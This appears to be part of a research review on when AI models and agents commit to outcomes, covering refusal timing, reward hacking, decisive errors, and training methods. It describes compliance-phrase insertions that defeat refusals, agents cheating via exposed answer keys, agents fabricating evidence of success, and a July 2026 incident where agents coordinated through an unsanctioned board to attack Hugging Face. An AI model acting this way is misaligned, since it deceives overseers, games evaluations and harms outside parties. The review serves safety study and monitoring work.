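The written thinking sometimes appears to lean first towards complying with the request and then towards refusing it. To test whether these switches matter, Ri and colleagues used 500 prompts, with four chains of thought for each. Three other language models labelled every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of the chains contained at least one switch between compliance and refusal.

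For each switch, they cut the thinking just before and just after it, and sampled 100 final replies from each cut. They called the outcome locked if at least 95% of the replies from the earlier cut were of one kind, either refusals or non-refusals. The outcome was already locked at 73% to 77% of the switches. Between 71% and 92% of switches, depending on the model, produced no statistically significant change in the share of refusals.

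With 100 replies on each side, this test would often miss a change of less than about 14 percentage points when the outcome was open, so some of the "performative" switches may have had small effects. Of the switches that did have a clear effect, 87% to 98% moved the outcome in the direction the text suggested. The thinking can therefore influence refusal in the way it appears to, but it seldom does in these models.

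### Whether settling early is a fault

Ri and colleagues note that early predictability is not a fault in itself. A model does not need to deliberate for long to refuse a plainly dangerous request or answer an ordinary one. Boppana and colleagues also saw early predictability on easy exam questions.

But clear-cut requests should also produce correct decisions, and these models made many errors:

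| Model | Harmful prompts it complied with | Harmless prompts it refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 6.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 21.2% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 38.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 26.5% | 44.9% |

Ri and colleagues chose benchmarks that are hard for these models, so the rates are not typical of everyday use. On AdvBench, an older set of direct harmful requests, the same four models complied only 3% to 12% of the time. Still, hard prompts are where deliberation ought to help, and on them the outcome was often both settled and wrong.

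Thinking also did not make any of the four models better at both refusing harmful prompts and complying with harmless ones. It made gpt-oss-20b refuse more of both, and it mostly moved the other three towards complying with both. Forcing the models to continue past the point where they would normally stop made little further difference. This failure to improve on both measures is the stronger evidence of a fault, because useful deliberation should separate harmful prompts from harmless ones better, regardless of when the decision settles.

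The tests covered only models of about 7 to 20 billion parameters. A more capable model might make better use of its thinking, or it might judge hard requests correctly from the start, in which case deciding early would do no harm.

### Prompts on which the thinking decides

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found that the chain of thought plays a larger role. They ran 1,946 prompts, some of them borderline, on four models, two of which Ri and colleagues also tested. They generated five chains of thought for each prompt and sampled five replies from each finished chain. A grader scored every reply from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

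In all four models, replies to the same prompt varied substantially less when they came from the same chain of thought than when they came from different ones, so the prompt alone did not determine the outcome. For gpt-oss-20b, fixing the chain reduced the average standard deviation of the scores to 0.003, which means the score was almost entirely determined once the chain was finished.

This is compatible with the success of Ri and colleagues' probe, which can detect differences between prompts, while the thinking decides the outcome for prompts that could go either way. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose 32 such prompts for each of two models. They selected prompts for which different chains of thought led to different outcomes, but replies from the same chain agreed. They then adapted Bogdan and colleagues' method, regenerating the thinking and the reply ten times from successive sentences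 in the chain.

In an 8-billion-parameter model trained to reason on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, the outcome was often settled after the first sentence of the thinking. Two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite results. For one harmful request, 15 reruns from one opening averaged a compliance score of 0.98, and 15 from another averaged 0. A second model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs responded to the same openings in broadly the same way, perhaps because both models had learned the association between opening and outcome from DeepSeek-R1.

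In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome settled more gradually over the chain. Its developer trained it to reason about written safety policies, while no such training is documented for the model whose outcome settled at the first sentence. This difference may matter, but the two models also differ in size, design and the rest of their training. Both sets of results cover only prompts selected because the thinking determined the outcome, so they do not show how often that happens.

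### A refusal signal that collapses at the end

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, found what appears to be a late reversal. They trained a probe to tell refusals from ordinary replies and applied it to every token of the thinking. In several models with weak safety training, the probe's refusal score rose, stayed high through most of the thinking, and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the reply. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff and interpret it as the suppression of an intention to refuse.

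They traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Switching off about 3% of the heads brought the share of harmful replies below 10%. Cutting the thinking short also led to more refusals. Something in the completed thinking or near its end therefore makes these models more likely to comply. Ri and colleagues likewise found that more thinking made three of their four models comply more often.

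The high score before the drop is harder to interpret. Yin and colleagues trained their probe on refusals of harmful requests and normal replies to harmless ones, so it may have partly learned to detect harmful content. If so, the score could stay high because the model identified the request as dangerous, as the medical model did in the six cases where it complied, and would not show that refusal was likely. Ri and colleagues trained their probe on actual outcomes, including cases where the models answered harmful prompts, so this concern applies less to their probe.

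Yamaguchi and colleagues found that in one of the models with a cliff, the outcome was often settled after the first sentence. Both results can be right. If the last tokens of the thinking almost always suppress refusal after a certain opening, nearly all reruns from that opening will comply, even while a probe's refusal score is still high. The cliff would then be a late stage in carrying out an outcome settled long before. However, the two studies used different prompts, and nobody has tested this explanation by rerunning generation from just before and just after the cliff.

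### When a word is written and where it stands

In left-to-right generation, the first token written is also the first token of the reply, so we can't tell from these experiments whether refusal depends on early steps or on early positions. Diffusion language models can fill in tokens out of order, which lets researchers test the two separately. *Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied two of these models, LLaDA (8 billion parameters) and Dream (7 billion), each in a base and a safety-trained version.

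The safety-trained models usually refused in stock wording. On the StrongREJECT benchmark, 97% of LLaDA's safe replies took the form of an apology and a statement that it could not assist. Wang and colleagues found that the models most often predicted the words "sorry" and "can't" within the first 8% of the denoising steps and within roughly the first 2% to 8% of positions in the reply. The program had not necessarily fixed these predictions in place.

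Early steps and early positions coincided here, so Wang and colleagues separated them by intervention. Before denoising began, they wrote a short refusal at one of five places in an otherwise masked reply of 128 tokens, and let the model fill in the rest. These are the shares of unsafe replies from the two base models:

| Where the refusal stood | LLaDA base | Dream base |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal inserted | 86.3% | 66.5% |
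| At the start | 7.7% | 10.9% |
| 12.5% of the way through | 16.6% | 24.6% |
| 25% | 35.1% | 35.8% |
| Halfway | 35.5% | 48.6% |
| 75% | 41.9% | 60.4% |

A refusal three quarters of the way through the reply still cut LLaDA's unsafe rate by more than half. It could affect the earlier text because a diffusion model fills in each gap using the text on both sides, whereas a left-to-right model would have written that text before reaching the refusal. But the refusal's position mattered a great deal, and for Dream the same late refusal lowered the rate by only about six points.

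All of these insertions took place before the first step, so the table shows only the effect of position. To test the effect of timing, Wang and colleagues let generation run normally up to a chosen step between 1 and 64. If the model's top prediction at any masked position was then "sorry" or "can't", they fixed that word in place. In the base models, doing this at the earliest steps lowered the unsafe rate, but the benefit gradually disappeared after step 8.

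This suggests a short early window, but the experimenters intervened only at steps where the model was already predicting a refusal word. Such predictions may become rarer as the reply fills up with other text, so late interventions could appear ineffective partly because they seldom took place. Inserting the word at every step, whatever the model predicted, would distinguish a short window from a lack of late interventions.

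### Refusals that appear and then vanish

Wang and colleagues also looked for refusal words in generations that ended badly. They listed words that safety training makes more likely and tracked them over the first 16 positions. They counted a generation as containing a refusal signal if one of these words was the top prediction at any of those positions at any step. They measured the longest run of steps for which the signal stayed above a threshold before the program fixed the token.

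| Safety-trained model and final reply | Contained a refusal signal | Fixed a refusal word | Average longest run (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, unsafe | 98% | 4% | 7.4 |
| LLaDA, safe | 100% | 98% | 21.3 |
| Dream, unsafe | 96% | 2% | 4.9 |
| Dream, safe | 100% | 100% | 18.8 |

Nearly every unsafe reply passed through a state in which a refusal word was the most likely choice at some position. Safe replies differed from unsafe ones in how long this signal lasted and whether the refusal word was ever written. A monitor that raised an alarm at the first sign of refusal could not tell the two groups apart, but one that measured how long the signal lasted might.

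The 98% figure may overstate how close the unsafe replies came to refusing. LLaDA's list includes "sorry", "cannot" and "unable", but also "but", "information" and "provide", which occur in many helpful replies. Wang and colleagues removed words that were also common in replies to harmless prompts, but those prompts came from a programming benchmark, where such words would be rare anyway. A comparison with ordinary questions would show how much of the signal is specific to refusal.

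### Fixing refusal words early

Wang and colleagues used these findings to change how the program decides which tokens to keep. They call their method refusal-aware early commitment, where "commitment" means fixing a token permanently, not settling the outcome. It leaves the model's weights alone and acts only in the first eight denoising steps and the first eight positions. At a position that is still masked, it fixes the most likely refusal word if the following conditions hold for three steps in a row:

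- The refusal words together have at least a minimum probability, about 0.6% for LLaDA and 0.2% for Dream.
- Their combined probability exceeds that of a short list of words typical of compliance, such as "Sure", by at least 0.1 percentage points.
- At least one refusal word is among the ten most likely tokens.

It can do this at most twice in a reply. The probability thresholds are very low, so the method can write a refusal word to which the model assigns a low probability at that position. The method relies more on the signal's persistence and its lead over the compliance words than on the signal's strength.

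The method reduced unsafe replies in most tests. HarmBench is another set of harmful requests, and its adversarial version is designed to defeat the safety training of diffusion models.

| Unsafe replies | LLaDA, normal | LLaDA, with early fixing | Dream, normal | Dream, with early fixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 1.3% | 1.6% | 1.9% | 0% |
| HarmBench | 28.8% | 23.3% | 10.0% | 5.3% |
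| HarmBench, adversarial | 40.5% | 34.0% | 26.5% | 12.8% |

The slight rise for LLaDA on StrongREJECT is one more unsafe reply out of 313. On a smaller adversarial test, two people who read LLaDA's full replies also found fewer unsafe ones with the method. One found 7% unsafe instead of 14%, and the other found 8% instead of 12%. But about a third of LLaDA's replies on adversarial HarmBench were unsafe even with the method. It can preserve a refusal signal only if the signal lasts for a few steps, and in the unsafe replies the signal was often brief.

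Accuracy on school mathematics and sorting news articles fell by no more than half a percentage point. Those tasks seldom resemble harmful requests, so the scores are weak evidence about whether the model refuses harmless questions on sensitive subjects, which is the more likely problem.

Some results from varying the settings are consistent with an early window. On an adversarial set of 100 prompts, the standard method lowered LLaDA's unsafe rate from 8% to 6%. Intervening only in the first two or four steps lowered it to 5%, while extending the intervention to 16 or 64 steps gave 8%, no better than normal generation. These differences amount to only a few replies each, so they add little to the other evidence.

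### Whether the middle of the reply matters more

Xie, Song and Luo (2025), in *Where to Start Alignment?*, concluded instead that the middle tokens matter more for safety than the first ones. They asked the safety-trained LLaDA 100 harmful questions and inserted a phrase that pointed towards compliance at the first, 40th, 80th, 120th or 160th token. The model gave harmful replies more often the later the phrase appeared. When the phrase was at the start, the model often began by agreeing but soon returned to refusing.

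Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on the same model, LLaDA, and found the reverse. A phrase of agreement raised the model's unsafe rate from 1.3% to 93.9% when placed at the start, but only to 29.7% when placed three quarters of the way through.

The experiments differ in several ways:

| | Wang and colleagues | Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted phrase | The same at every position | Agreement at the start, a phrase from the middle of a procedure elsewhere |
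| Last position tested | About token 96 of 128 | Token 160 |
| Grading | Safe or unsafe | Harmfulness from 1 to 5, counting only scores above 3 |

The most serious problem for a claim about position is that Xie and colleagues used a different phrase in the middle than at the start. A phrase from the middle of a procedure implies that instructions have already begun, so the model has to make the surrounding text fit. The phrase's effect may come from that implication rather than its position. Wang and colleagues kept the wording constant, which makes theirs the better test of position alone. However, their phrase reads more naturally at the start of a reply than in the middle, which may have weakened it at later positions. Testing both kinds of phrase at every position, with one grading method, could settle the disagreement.

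Both studies found that even after opening a reply with a refusal, a diffusion model sometimes gave harmful content that fitted a phrase later in the reply.

They also do not conflict about early steps. Xie and colleagues inserted every phrase before denoising began, so their "middle" tokens were among the earliest in time. LLaDA would seldom write such tokens first in ordinary use. In the 50 generations that Xie and colleagues followed, it filled in replies largely from left to right, for both harmful and harmless prompts. This explains why refusal words in normal generation are early in both position and time. It also means that the inserted phrases put the model in states it would rarely reach by itself.

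### Refusal at any step

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *A2D*, also separated time from position, but by changing the order in which the model filled in the text. They adapted Qi and colleagues' measurement to two safety-trained versions of LLaDA and their common base model. At each step, they compared the models' predictions for the next position to be filled in a harmful reply. They did this for three orders: left to right, most confident position first, and random.

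The divergence was high in the earliest steps and faded quickly in all three orders. In the random order, the first positions filled could be anywhere in the reply, so position alone cannot explain the fading. It depends on how much of the harmful reply is already visible. This result supports Wang and colleagues' claim that early steps matter in their own right. Like Qi and colleagues' measurement, however, it shows where two models differ, not how often they go on to refuse.

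Jeung and colleagues then trained the models to produce an end-of-text token at any masked position in a harmful reply, however much of it was already filled in. In a test where the models completed partly written harmful replies, the share of harmful results fell from 82.9% to 1.3% for LLaDA and from 84.4% to zero for Dream. The retrained models could stop a harmful reply at steps where the usual safety training has little effect.

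This result need not contradict the narrow early window that Wang and colleagues found, because the two groups measured different things. Wang and colleagues left the models' weights unchanged and tested when a refusal word alters the outcome, whereas Jeung and colleagues changed the weights and started their test from text that was already harmful. The result from Jeung and colleagues suggests that the early window comes from how developers have trained these models, and that generating text by denoising does not require it.

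## Cheating and agent actions: whether longer trajectories show the same pattern

The timing of refusals may be a poor guide to when agents commit to cheating or to harmful actions. A chatbot has the whole request before it starts writing, which may be why so many refusals are decided at the prompt or shortly after it. An agent receives new information after every action. It may work for an hour before it opens a file that contains the answer key, and it can't copy the answers until then.

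The variance identity still holds for an agent's run, but the steps include the environment's responses as well as the model's tokens. Suppose an agent copies an answer key whenever it finds one, and finds one in half of its runs. Its probability of cheating stays at 0.5 until the search ends, then jumps to 0 or 1. The search result is the decisive step, even though the agent would have copied the key at any point in the run.

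### Answers that start from a hint

Cheating is easiest to study when the experimenter puts the shortcut in the prompt. In *Self-Commitment Latency*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a 3-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 the same 50 grade-school math problems twice, once alone and once with the correct answer added as a hint. After the model had written its full reasoning, they truncated the text at 30-token intervals, forced five quick answers at each point, and counted how many matched the model's final answer. The self-commitment latency is the share of the reasoning that passes before at least four of the five match.

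The median latency was 73% without the hint and 3% with it. Latency distinguished the two kinds of reasoning with an AUROC of 0.878, and the unhinted run settled later in 43 of the 50 pairs. The average share of forced answers that disagreed with the final one did slightly better, at 0.904. On the 40 problems the model got right both times, the two AUROCs rose to 0.931 and 0.980, so the method does more than detect wrong answers, which also tend to form late. An earlier method, TRACE, measures how soon cut-off reasoning earns a high score from a grader. Latency needs no grader because it compares the forced answers with the model's own final answer.

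Shen and colleagues expected honest reasoning to backtrack, with agreement falling as the model revised its guesses. They measured the share of tokens in stretches where agreement fell and got an AUROC of 0.52, no better than chance. The median run had no such stretch, with or without the hint. Five forced answers per cut may be too few to detect small reversals, but on this evidence backtracking is not a usable sign of honest work.

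Shen and colleagues prompted the model to cheat and left the hint in the prompt while forcing early answers, so the model could simply copy it. They also compared each hinted run with an honest run on the same problem, but a monitor in ordinary use would have no honest run for comparison. Boppana and colleagues found that models often settle early on easy questions without any shortcut, so a short latency alone is weak evidence of cheating.

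Forced answers can also make commitment appear later than it is, and the 73% estimate is probably too late. The model solved 40 of the 50 problems without the hint, so a fresh attempt from the prompt would often have reached the same answer.

### Cheating that begins partway through a run

Agents sometimes reward hack, meaning they earn a good score without doing what the score is meant to measure. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 38 research tasks without telling them to cheat. They examined 57 runs in which an agent had cheated and looked for the first step that showed a tendency to exploit the evaluation. They found such a step in 51 of the runs. The median position of this step was 71% of the way through the run, and in 30 of the 51 runs it fell in the final third. The annotations link 27 of these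 steps to something the agent had observed, such as exposed test labels or a lenient scoring rule, and the other 24 to the agent's own reasoning.

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 314 public benchmark runs that contained reward hacking. Three people reviewed each run. The median first attempt at reward hacking came 60% of the way through the run, and the median first success came at 76%. The agents did legitimate work before exploiting anything, although they often began exploring early. The weaknesses they used were present from the start. The collection includes cheating that experimenters elicited, so its timing may not be typical.

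These onsets are later than they would be if the risk of cheating were constant. If an agent had the same chance of starting to cheat at every action of a fixed-length run, at least half of the first attempts would fall in the first half. But cheating can also make the onset look later by shortening the run, because an agent with a passing score has little reason to continue. If an agent finds the test labels at action 14, uses them, and submits at action 20, the onset is 70% of the way through the run. If it had ignored them and worked honestly until action 40, the discovery would have come at 35%.

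An agent may also be committed to cheating before the cheating is visible. Huang and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, without random sampling, so a rerun in an identical environment should largely repeat the original. An agent that cheated at action 30 may therefore have been certain to cheat from the start. The 71% figure measures when an observer could first have noticed the cheating, which matters for monitoring, but it doesn't measure when the outcome was still open.

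The pattern after the first offence is clearer. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had agents play ten games of Wordle in a row, with a memory of earlier games and a hidden way to read the solution. Three models cheated, often only after several games, but once they had done so they almost always cheated again. The simpler explanation is that an agent remembers where it found the solution file, though one act of cheating may also encourage the next. Telling an agent about the file without letting it cheat first would separate the two effects.

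### Locating the error that sank a failed run

Researchers have studied the timing of ordinary failures more than the timing of cheating. Many look for a "decisive error", but they define it differently.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of failed runs by teams of agents. Human annotators first chose the agent most responsible for each failure, then one of that agent's steps. The guidelines allowed some subjectivity, and the annotators discussed and voted on uncertain cases. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines the decisive step more formally as the earliest one at which replacing just that one action with an ideal one turns failure into success. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) also takes the earliest such step, but assumes that the rest of the run unfolds correctly after the correction.

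A decisive error in this sense can have almost no leverage. Suppose an agent doesn't know how a tool works and would enter the wrong command at step 5 in 99 of 100 reruns. Step 5 is decisive because an ideal command would rescue the run. But another command the agent was likely to write would rarely help, and the failure was nearly certain from the prompt. The definition therefore identifies steps where outside help would have worked, even when the agent had little chance of succeeding on its own.

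Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, collected the largest set of these labels, covering 1,184 failed runs by coding agents built on seven models from 2025. They marked three points in each run:

- the decisive error, which they identified in hindsight as the one that determined the failure;
- lock-in, after which the agent never made a successful recovery;
- the first observable sign that something had gone wrong.

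The median decisive error came at step 7, while the median run lasted 27 steps. Half of the runs had locked in by about step 12, and the first visible sign typically came around step 16. The median gap between error and lock-in was one step, but 239 runs remained recoverable for more than ten steps after the error.

In one run, an agent tried to enter a code repository at step 2. The command failed without an error message, and the agent carried on as though it had worked. By step 6 it was building a website in the wrong folder. Nothing revealed the mistake until step 23, when a command reported that the folder was not a repository.

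A smaller study also found that errors came early. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Anthropic's model Claude read failed runs by teams of agents and mark the earliest fault that contributed to the final failure. In the 88 runs from Who&When, the median fault came 18% of the way through. They did not check Claude's labels against human labels made under the same rules.

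The timing of these errors differs sharply from that of cheating:

| Event | Runs | Median position |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive error by a coding agent | 1,184 | Step 7, with a median run of 27 steps |
| Earliest fault in a team of agents | 88 | 18% of the way through |
| First attempt at cheating on a benchmark | 314 | 60% of the way through |
| First visible tendency to cheat on a research task | 51 | 71% of the way through |

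Part of the difference is plausibly real, since an agent can make a false assumption at its first action but often has to find a weakness before it can exploit one. However, the labels also differ. Annotators of failed runs trace the failure back to its source, while annotators of cheating mark when it first becomes visible. If they had traced the cheating back to the first search for weaknesses, the gap would probably be smaller.

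### How well people and models find the error

These labels have no known correct answer to check against, so researchers report how closely annotators agree. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, two people reviewed every failed run and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.78 and 0.94 for the main labels (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Both reviewed a draft written by Claude, which may have made their answers more similar.

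Agreement was lower when the procedures differed. Wang and colleagues marked the same step that humans had chosen as decisive in 40 of the 88 Who&When runs, and were within one step of it in 52. They marked an earlier step in 37 runs, usually because the wrong assumption was already in a plan that the agent later acted on. They also found a fault that the original labels could not represent. In 25 of Who&When's 58 hand-built runs, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had given. The labels blamed an agent other than the coordinator for 21 of those failures.

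Automatic tools are least accurate where errors are most common. *TrajAudit* (2026) describes a tool that found the labelled step in 54% to 57% of cases when the error was near the middle of a coding run, but in only 19% to 26% when it was in the first fifth. An error at the start leaves no correct behaviour to compare it with, and the tool often chose a later step where a bad plan first showed in the code. Accuracy also depends on whether a tool has to identify the step or the agent. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that a tool can pick the wrong step and still identify the right agent, because one agent may act many times. More training data would be hard to produce because, as *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes, software can collect failed runs automatically but marking the decisive step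 takes expert work.

Detecting lock-in during a run is harder still. Zhao and colleagues had a second model read only the beginning of a run and judge whether the run had already locked in. When given the task's main requirements, the model caught 28.8% of the cases where the run had locked in. It flagged at most 8.7% of failures before lock-in, when a warning could still have helped.

### Whether an early error settles the outcome

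The early positions of these errors do not necessarily mean that the outcome was settled early. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs also contained at least one error, from which the agent recovered. In 92% of successful runs, the agent responded to a sign of trouble before recovery became impossible, compared with 37% of failed runs. The agent's response to an error therefore seems to matter a great deal. If an agent makes a mistake at step 7 and would correct it in half of all reruns, the outcome is still open after step 7. But annotators who see only a run in which the agent failed to correct the mistake will call step 7 decisive.

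Other failures may have been determined before the marked error. Zhao and colleagues attribute 32.8% of decisive errors to missing knowledge or ability, and an agent that lacks the knowledge it needs will probably fail again if it starts over. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent to just before its first fault would have been enough in only 35 of 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so they expected a restored agent to repeat it. They didn't restart the agents to test this.

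### False claims of success

Zhao and colleagues found fabricated success, meaning the agent claimed completion and gave false evidence for it, in 26% of the failed runs. In 84% of those cases the fabrication began at or after lock-in, and the median onset was the lock-in step itself. They conclude that fabrication is a response to failure rather than its cause.

The match with lock-in follows partly from how lock-in is defined. Lock-in is the point after which the agent never recovers, and an agent that starts inventing evidence has usually stopped trying to recover. Annotators would therefore tend to place lock-in no later than the fabrication, even if the task was still solvable then. Still, this kind of deception usually seems to follow the error that caused the failure. An agent that sets out to mislead its overseers from its first action could show a different pattern.

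### How a record of unsafe actions affects the next one

An agent usually sees a record of its past actions when it chooses the next one, so one unsafe action could make another more likely. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) tested this with 100 short scenarios, each of which gave the model a record of three harmful actions and a choice of two safe and two unsafe next actions. When the prompt also told the model to stay consistent with the record, most of the 17 models chose an unsafe action in the great majority of scenarios. The instruction had little effect when the recorded actions were all safe. Unsafe choices generally became more common as the record included more harmful actions.

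Without the instruction, the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI never chose an unsafe action, despite the harmful record. Several other models often did. Rodríguez Salgado did not test a safe record without the instruction, so we can't tell how much of these models' unsafe behaviour the harmful record caused.

An early unsafe action can therefore matter beyond the harm it does directly, because it stays in the record and can influence later choices. But it doesn't necessarily commit the agent to a harmful course, since the strongest models returned to safe actions under a neutral prompt. The experiment tested only a single choice after actions the experimenter had written, with the models' reasoning switched off where possible. In a real run, the agent would have chosen those earlier actions itself, so a second unsafe action might follow the first only because the agent was already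 inclined to take both.

### What the July 2026 incident shows about timing

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives an unusually detailed timeline in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. The timeline shows approximately when each agent first found the board, posted on it and joined the attack.

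Many agents joined the attack because of an event outside their own run. On 11 July, one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and another reproduced the method and posted it on the board. The share of active agents taking part then rose from about 20% to over 90%. Some of them had been running for days, while those that reached the board once the attack was under way joined very soon after arriving, so agents could join late or early in their runs.

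When an agent committed also depends on the outcome class. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and had been looking for ways to cheat long before the attack on Hugging Face. An agent could have committed to some kind of cheating on 9 July, while whether it would take part in the attack still depended on what another agent would discover two days later.

METR's dates show when agents acted, but not when their participation became likely. Its investigators could not query the research model behind about 95% of the agents involved, so they could not rerun those agents from just before and just after the crucial messages. The agents' written reasoning doesn't show when they committed either. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, while at least one called it malicious and stayed out. Incident reports seldom establish when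 an agent committed, because they reconstruct a single course of events and a rerun requires the same model and a copy of its environment from the right moment.

### What reruns would have to measure

The evidence is uneven across the three kinds of misconduct. For deception, Zhao and colleagues' labels show when false claims of success appeared, but they cover only agents that had failed. For cheating, a shortcut in the prompt can settle an answer almost immediately, while a shortcut that agents have to find themselves usually appears in the second half of a run. For harmful actions, METR's timeline covers one incident, and Rodríguez Salgado's scenarios cover one choice each. None of these sources gives the outcome probability at successive points in a run, so they can't show whether a few steps account for most of the change in it.

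An experimenter could measure when an agent commits to an outcome by saving a copy of the environment before every action and restarting the agent from each copy. For a run of 40 actions, 20 restarts per action would come to 800 partial runs, or about as much computation as 400 full runs. Rare outcomes would need more restarts. If an agent cheats in 3% of its runs, 20 restarts from the beginning would contain 0.6 cases on average, too few to detect whether the next action doubled the risk. Concentrating the restarts around events that seem likely to matter, such as when the agent first sees an answer key, would take less computation but could miss an unexpected turning point. For an attack on an outside company, the experimenter would also have to build a simulated target, because a copy of the agent's own environment does not include the company's servers.

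## Training that treats some steps differently from others

Most training methods treat every step of a trajectory alike. In reinforcement learning, each token of a reply usually gets the same credit or blame for the final grade, and every step counts towards the penalty for drifting from the original model. If a few steps settle most of the outcome, developers might do better to train mainly on those steps, or to protect them from change. Researchers have tried both with reasoning models, image generators and chatbots, and many of the resulting methods beat uniform training. But most of these methods change several things at once, and few choose steps by measuring how much each one affects the outcome, so the reason for a gain is often unclear.

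### Learning only from the most uncertain tokens

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, trained reasoning models on only the 20% of their tokens with the highest entropy. They had first measured entropy in over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving AIME competition problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% exceeded 0.672, which is slightly below the entropy of an even choice between two tokens (0.693, using natural logarithms). The highest-entropy tokens were often words such as "however", "because" and "suppose", while the lowest-entropy tokens were often word endings or parts of formulas.

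The training worked as follows:

1. The model wrote a group of answers to each mathematics problem, and a program checked them.
2. Each answer received an advantage, which is its grade minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an answer inherits its advantage.
3. The algorithm updated the model using only the 20% of tokens in the batch with the highest entropy.

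The comparison models skipped the third step and learned from all tokens. Neither version had a KL penalty. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model size | AIME 2024, all tokens | AIME 2024, top 20% | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, top 20% | Six-test average, all tokens | Six-test average, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 33.3 | 34.6 | 25.4 | 26.3 | 53.7 | 54.2 |
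| 14 billion | 45.2 | 50.4 | 38.1 | 42.9 | 61.4 | 64.4 |
| 32 billion | 55.8 | 63.5 | 45.6 | 56.7 | 66.6 | 70.7 |

The smallest model did about equally well with either version, and the larger ones did better with the selective version. A year's AIME has only 30 problems, so the largest gain, 11 points, is about three problems. The 32-billion-parameter model also did better on programming problems, although its training data were mainly mathematical. With Llama-3.1-8B, the selective version did better too, but both versions scored so low on AIME that Wang and colleagues find this result less convincing.

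They also trained the 8-billion-parameter model on only the other 80% of tokens, and it did much worse than when trained on all of them. This is partly because an update pushes a token's score with a strength of one minus its probability, as described for refusals. If the model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 99% and 1%, the push is 0.01 when it draws the first and 0.99 when it draws the second, or about 0.02 on average. If the two tokens are equally likely, the push is always 0.5, about 25 times stronger. Dropping the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy therefore removes much less than 80% of the training signal.

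This helps explain why the selective version performed no worse, but not why the larger models improved. Wang and colleagues suggest that they improved because selective training kept them exploring. Training on the top 20% kept the models' average entropy higher than training on the top 10%, the top 50% or all tokens, at least until performance began to level off. If exploration is the reason, the chosen tokens need not be the ones that decide the answer, because leaving out the confident tokens may have been enough to stop the models from settling on one style of solution too soon.

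Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens "forking tokens", but they did not rerun generation to check whether these tokens change the outcome. A token that does change the outcome can have low entropy. The influential token in the earlier example, which the model picks 95% of the time, has an entropy of only 0.20 nats. A threshold of 0.672 would exclude that token but include an even choice between two synonyms.

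One of their experiments does suggest that high-entropy tokens matter as a group. Lowering the temperature at those tokens alone reduced AIME scores more than lowering it at all the others. Raising the temperature at the high-entropy tokens did far less harm than raising it at the others, where the change could make the text nonsensical. But the second result has an ordinary explanation, since there is often only one correct way to finish a word or a formula.

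Cui (2025) argues in *Beyond the Fork* that models also make errors at tokens where they are confident. Cui compared a 3-billion-parameter model with a stronger 8-billion-parameter one on over 300,000 tokens of difficult mathematics. Tokens where the smaller model was almost certain and the stronger model strongly disagreed were more common in solutions with wrong answers. These tokens included words that open a line of reasoning, such as "First", but also formatting marks.

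This is weak evidence against selective training. Two models can disagree about formatting without either being wrong, and harder problems may produce both more disagreement and more wrong answers. Cui did not test whether training on these tokens helps. Still, Cui's objection points to a real gap, because an algorithm that ignores confident tokens can't directly correct a confident mistake.

### Why the usual penalty restrains late steps most

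Developers often want to change an image model's style or accuracy without losing the variety of its pictures, but reinforcement learning tends to reduce variety even when the reward barely favours one kind of picture. *DiverseGRPO* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes this with an equation in which the share of each kind grows in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average. Suppose a model at first draws front views and side views equally often, with average rewards of 0.9 and 0.8. The odds of a front view then grow by a factor of e for every 10 units of training time, so after 46 units, 99% of the pictures are front views.

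Liu and colleagues measured where variety arises by having several pictures share their first denoising steps and then finish separately. The more steps the pictures shared, the more alike they were. The first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the total change in variety. This comes close to measuring leverage directly, although it covers how much pictures differ in general rather than one particular outcome class.

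The usual KL penalty restrains those early steps least. At each step, the original and the trained model both draw the next state from a bell curve of the same width, and training moves only the centre. The KL divergence between the two curves is the squared shift divided by twice the variance. Early steps add more random noise, so their curves are wider and the same shift costs less:

| Noise in the step (standard deviation) | KL cost of a shift of 0.1 | Largest possible change in any outcome's probability |
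|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (early) | 0.02 | 8 percentage points |
| 0.1 (late) | 0.5 | 38 percentage points |

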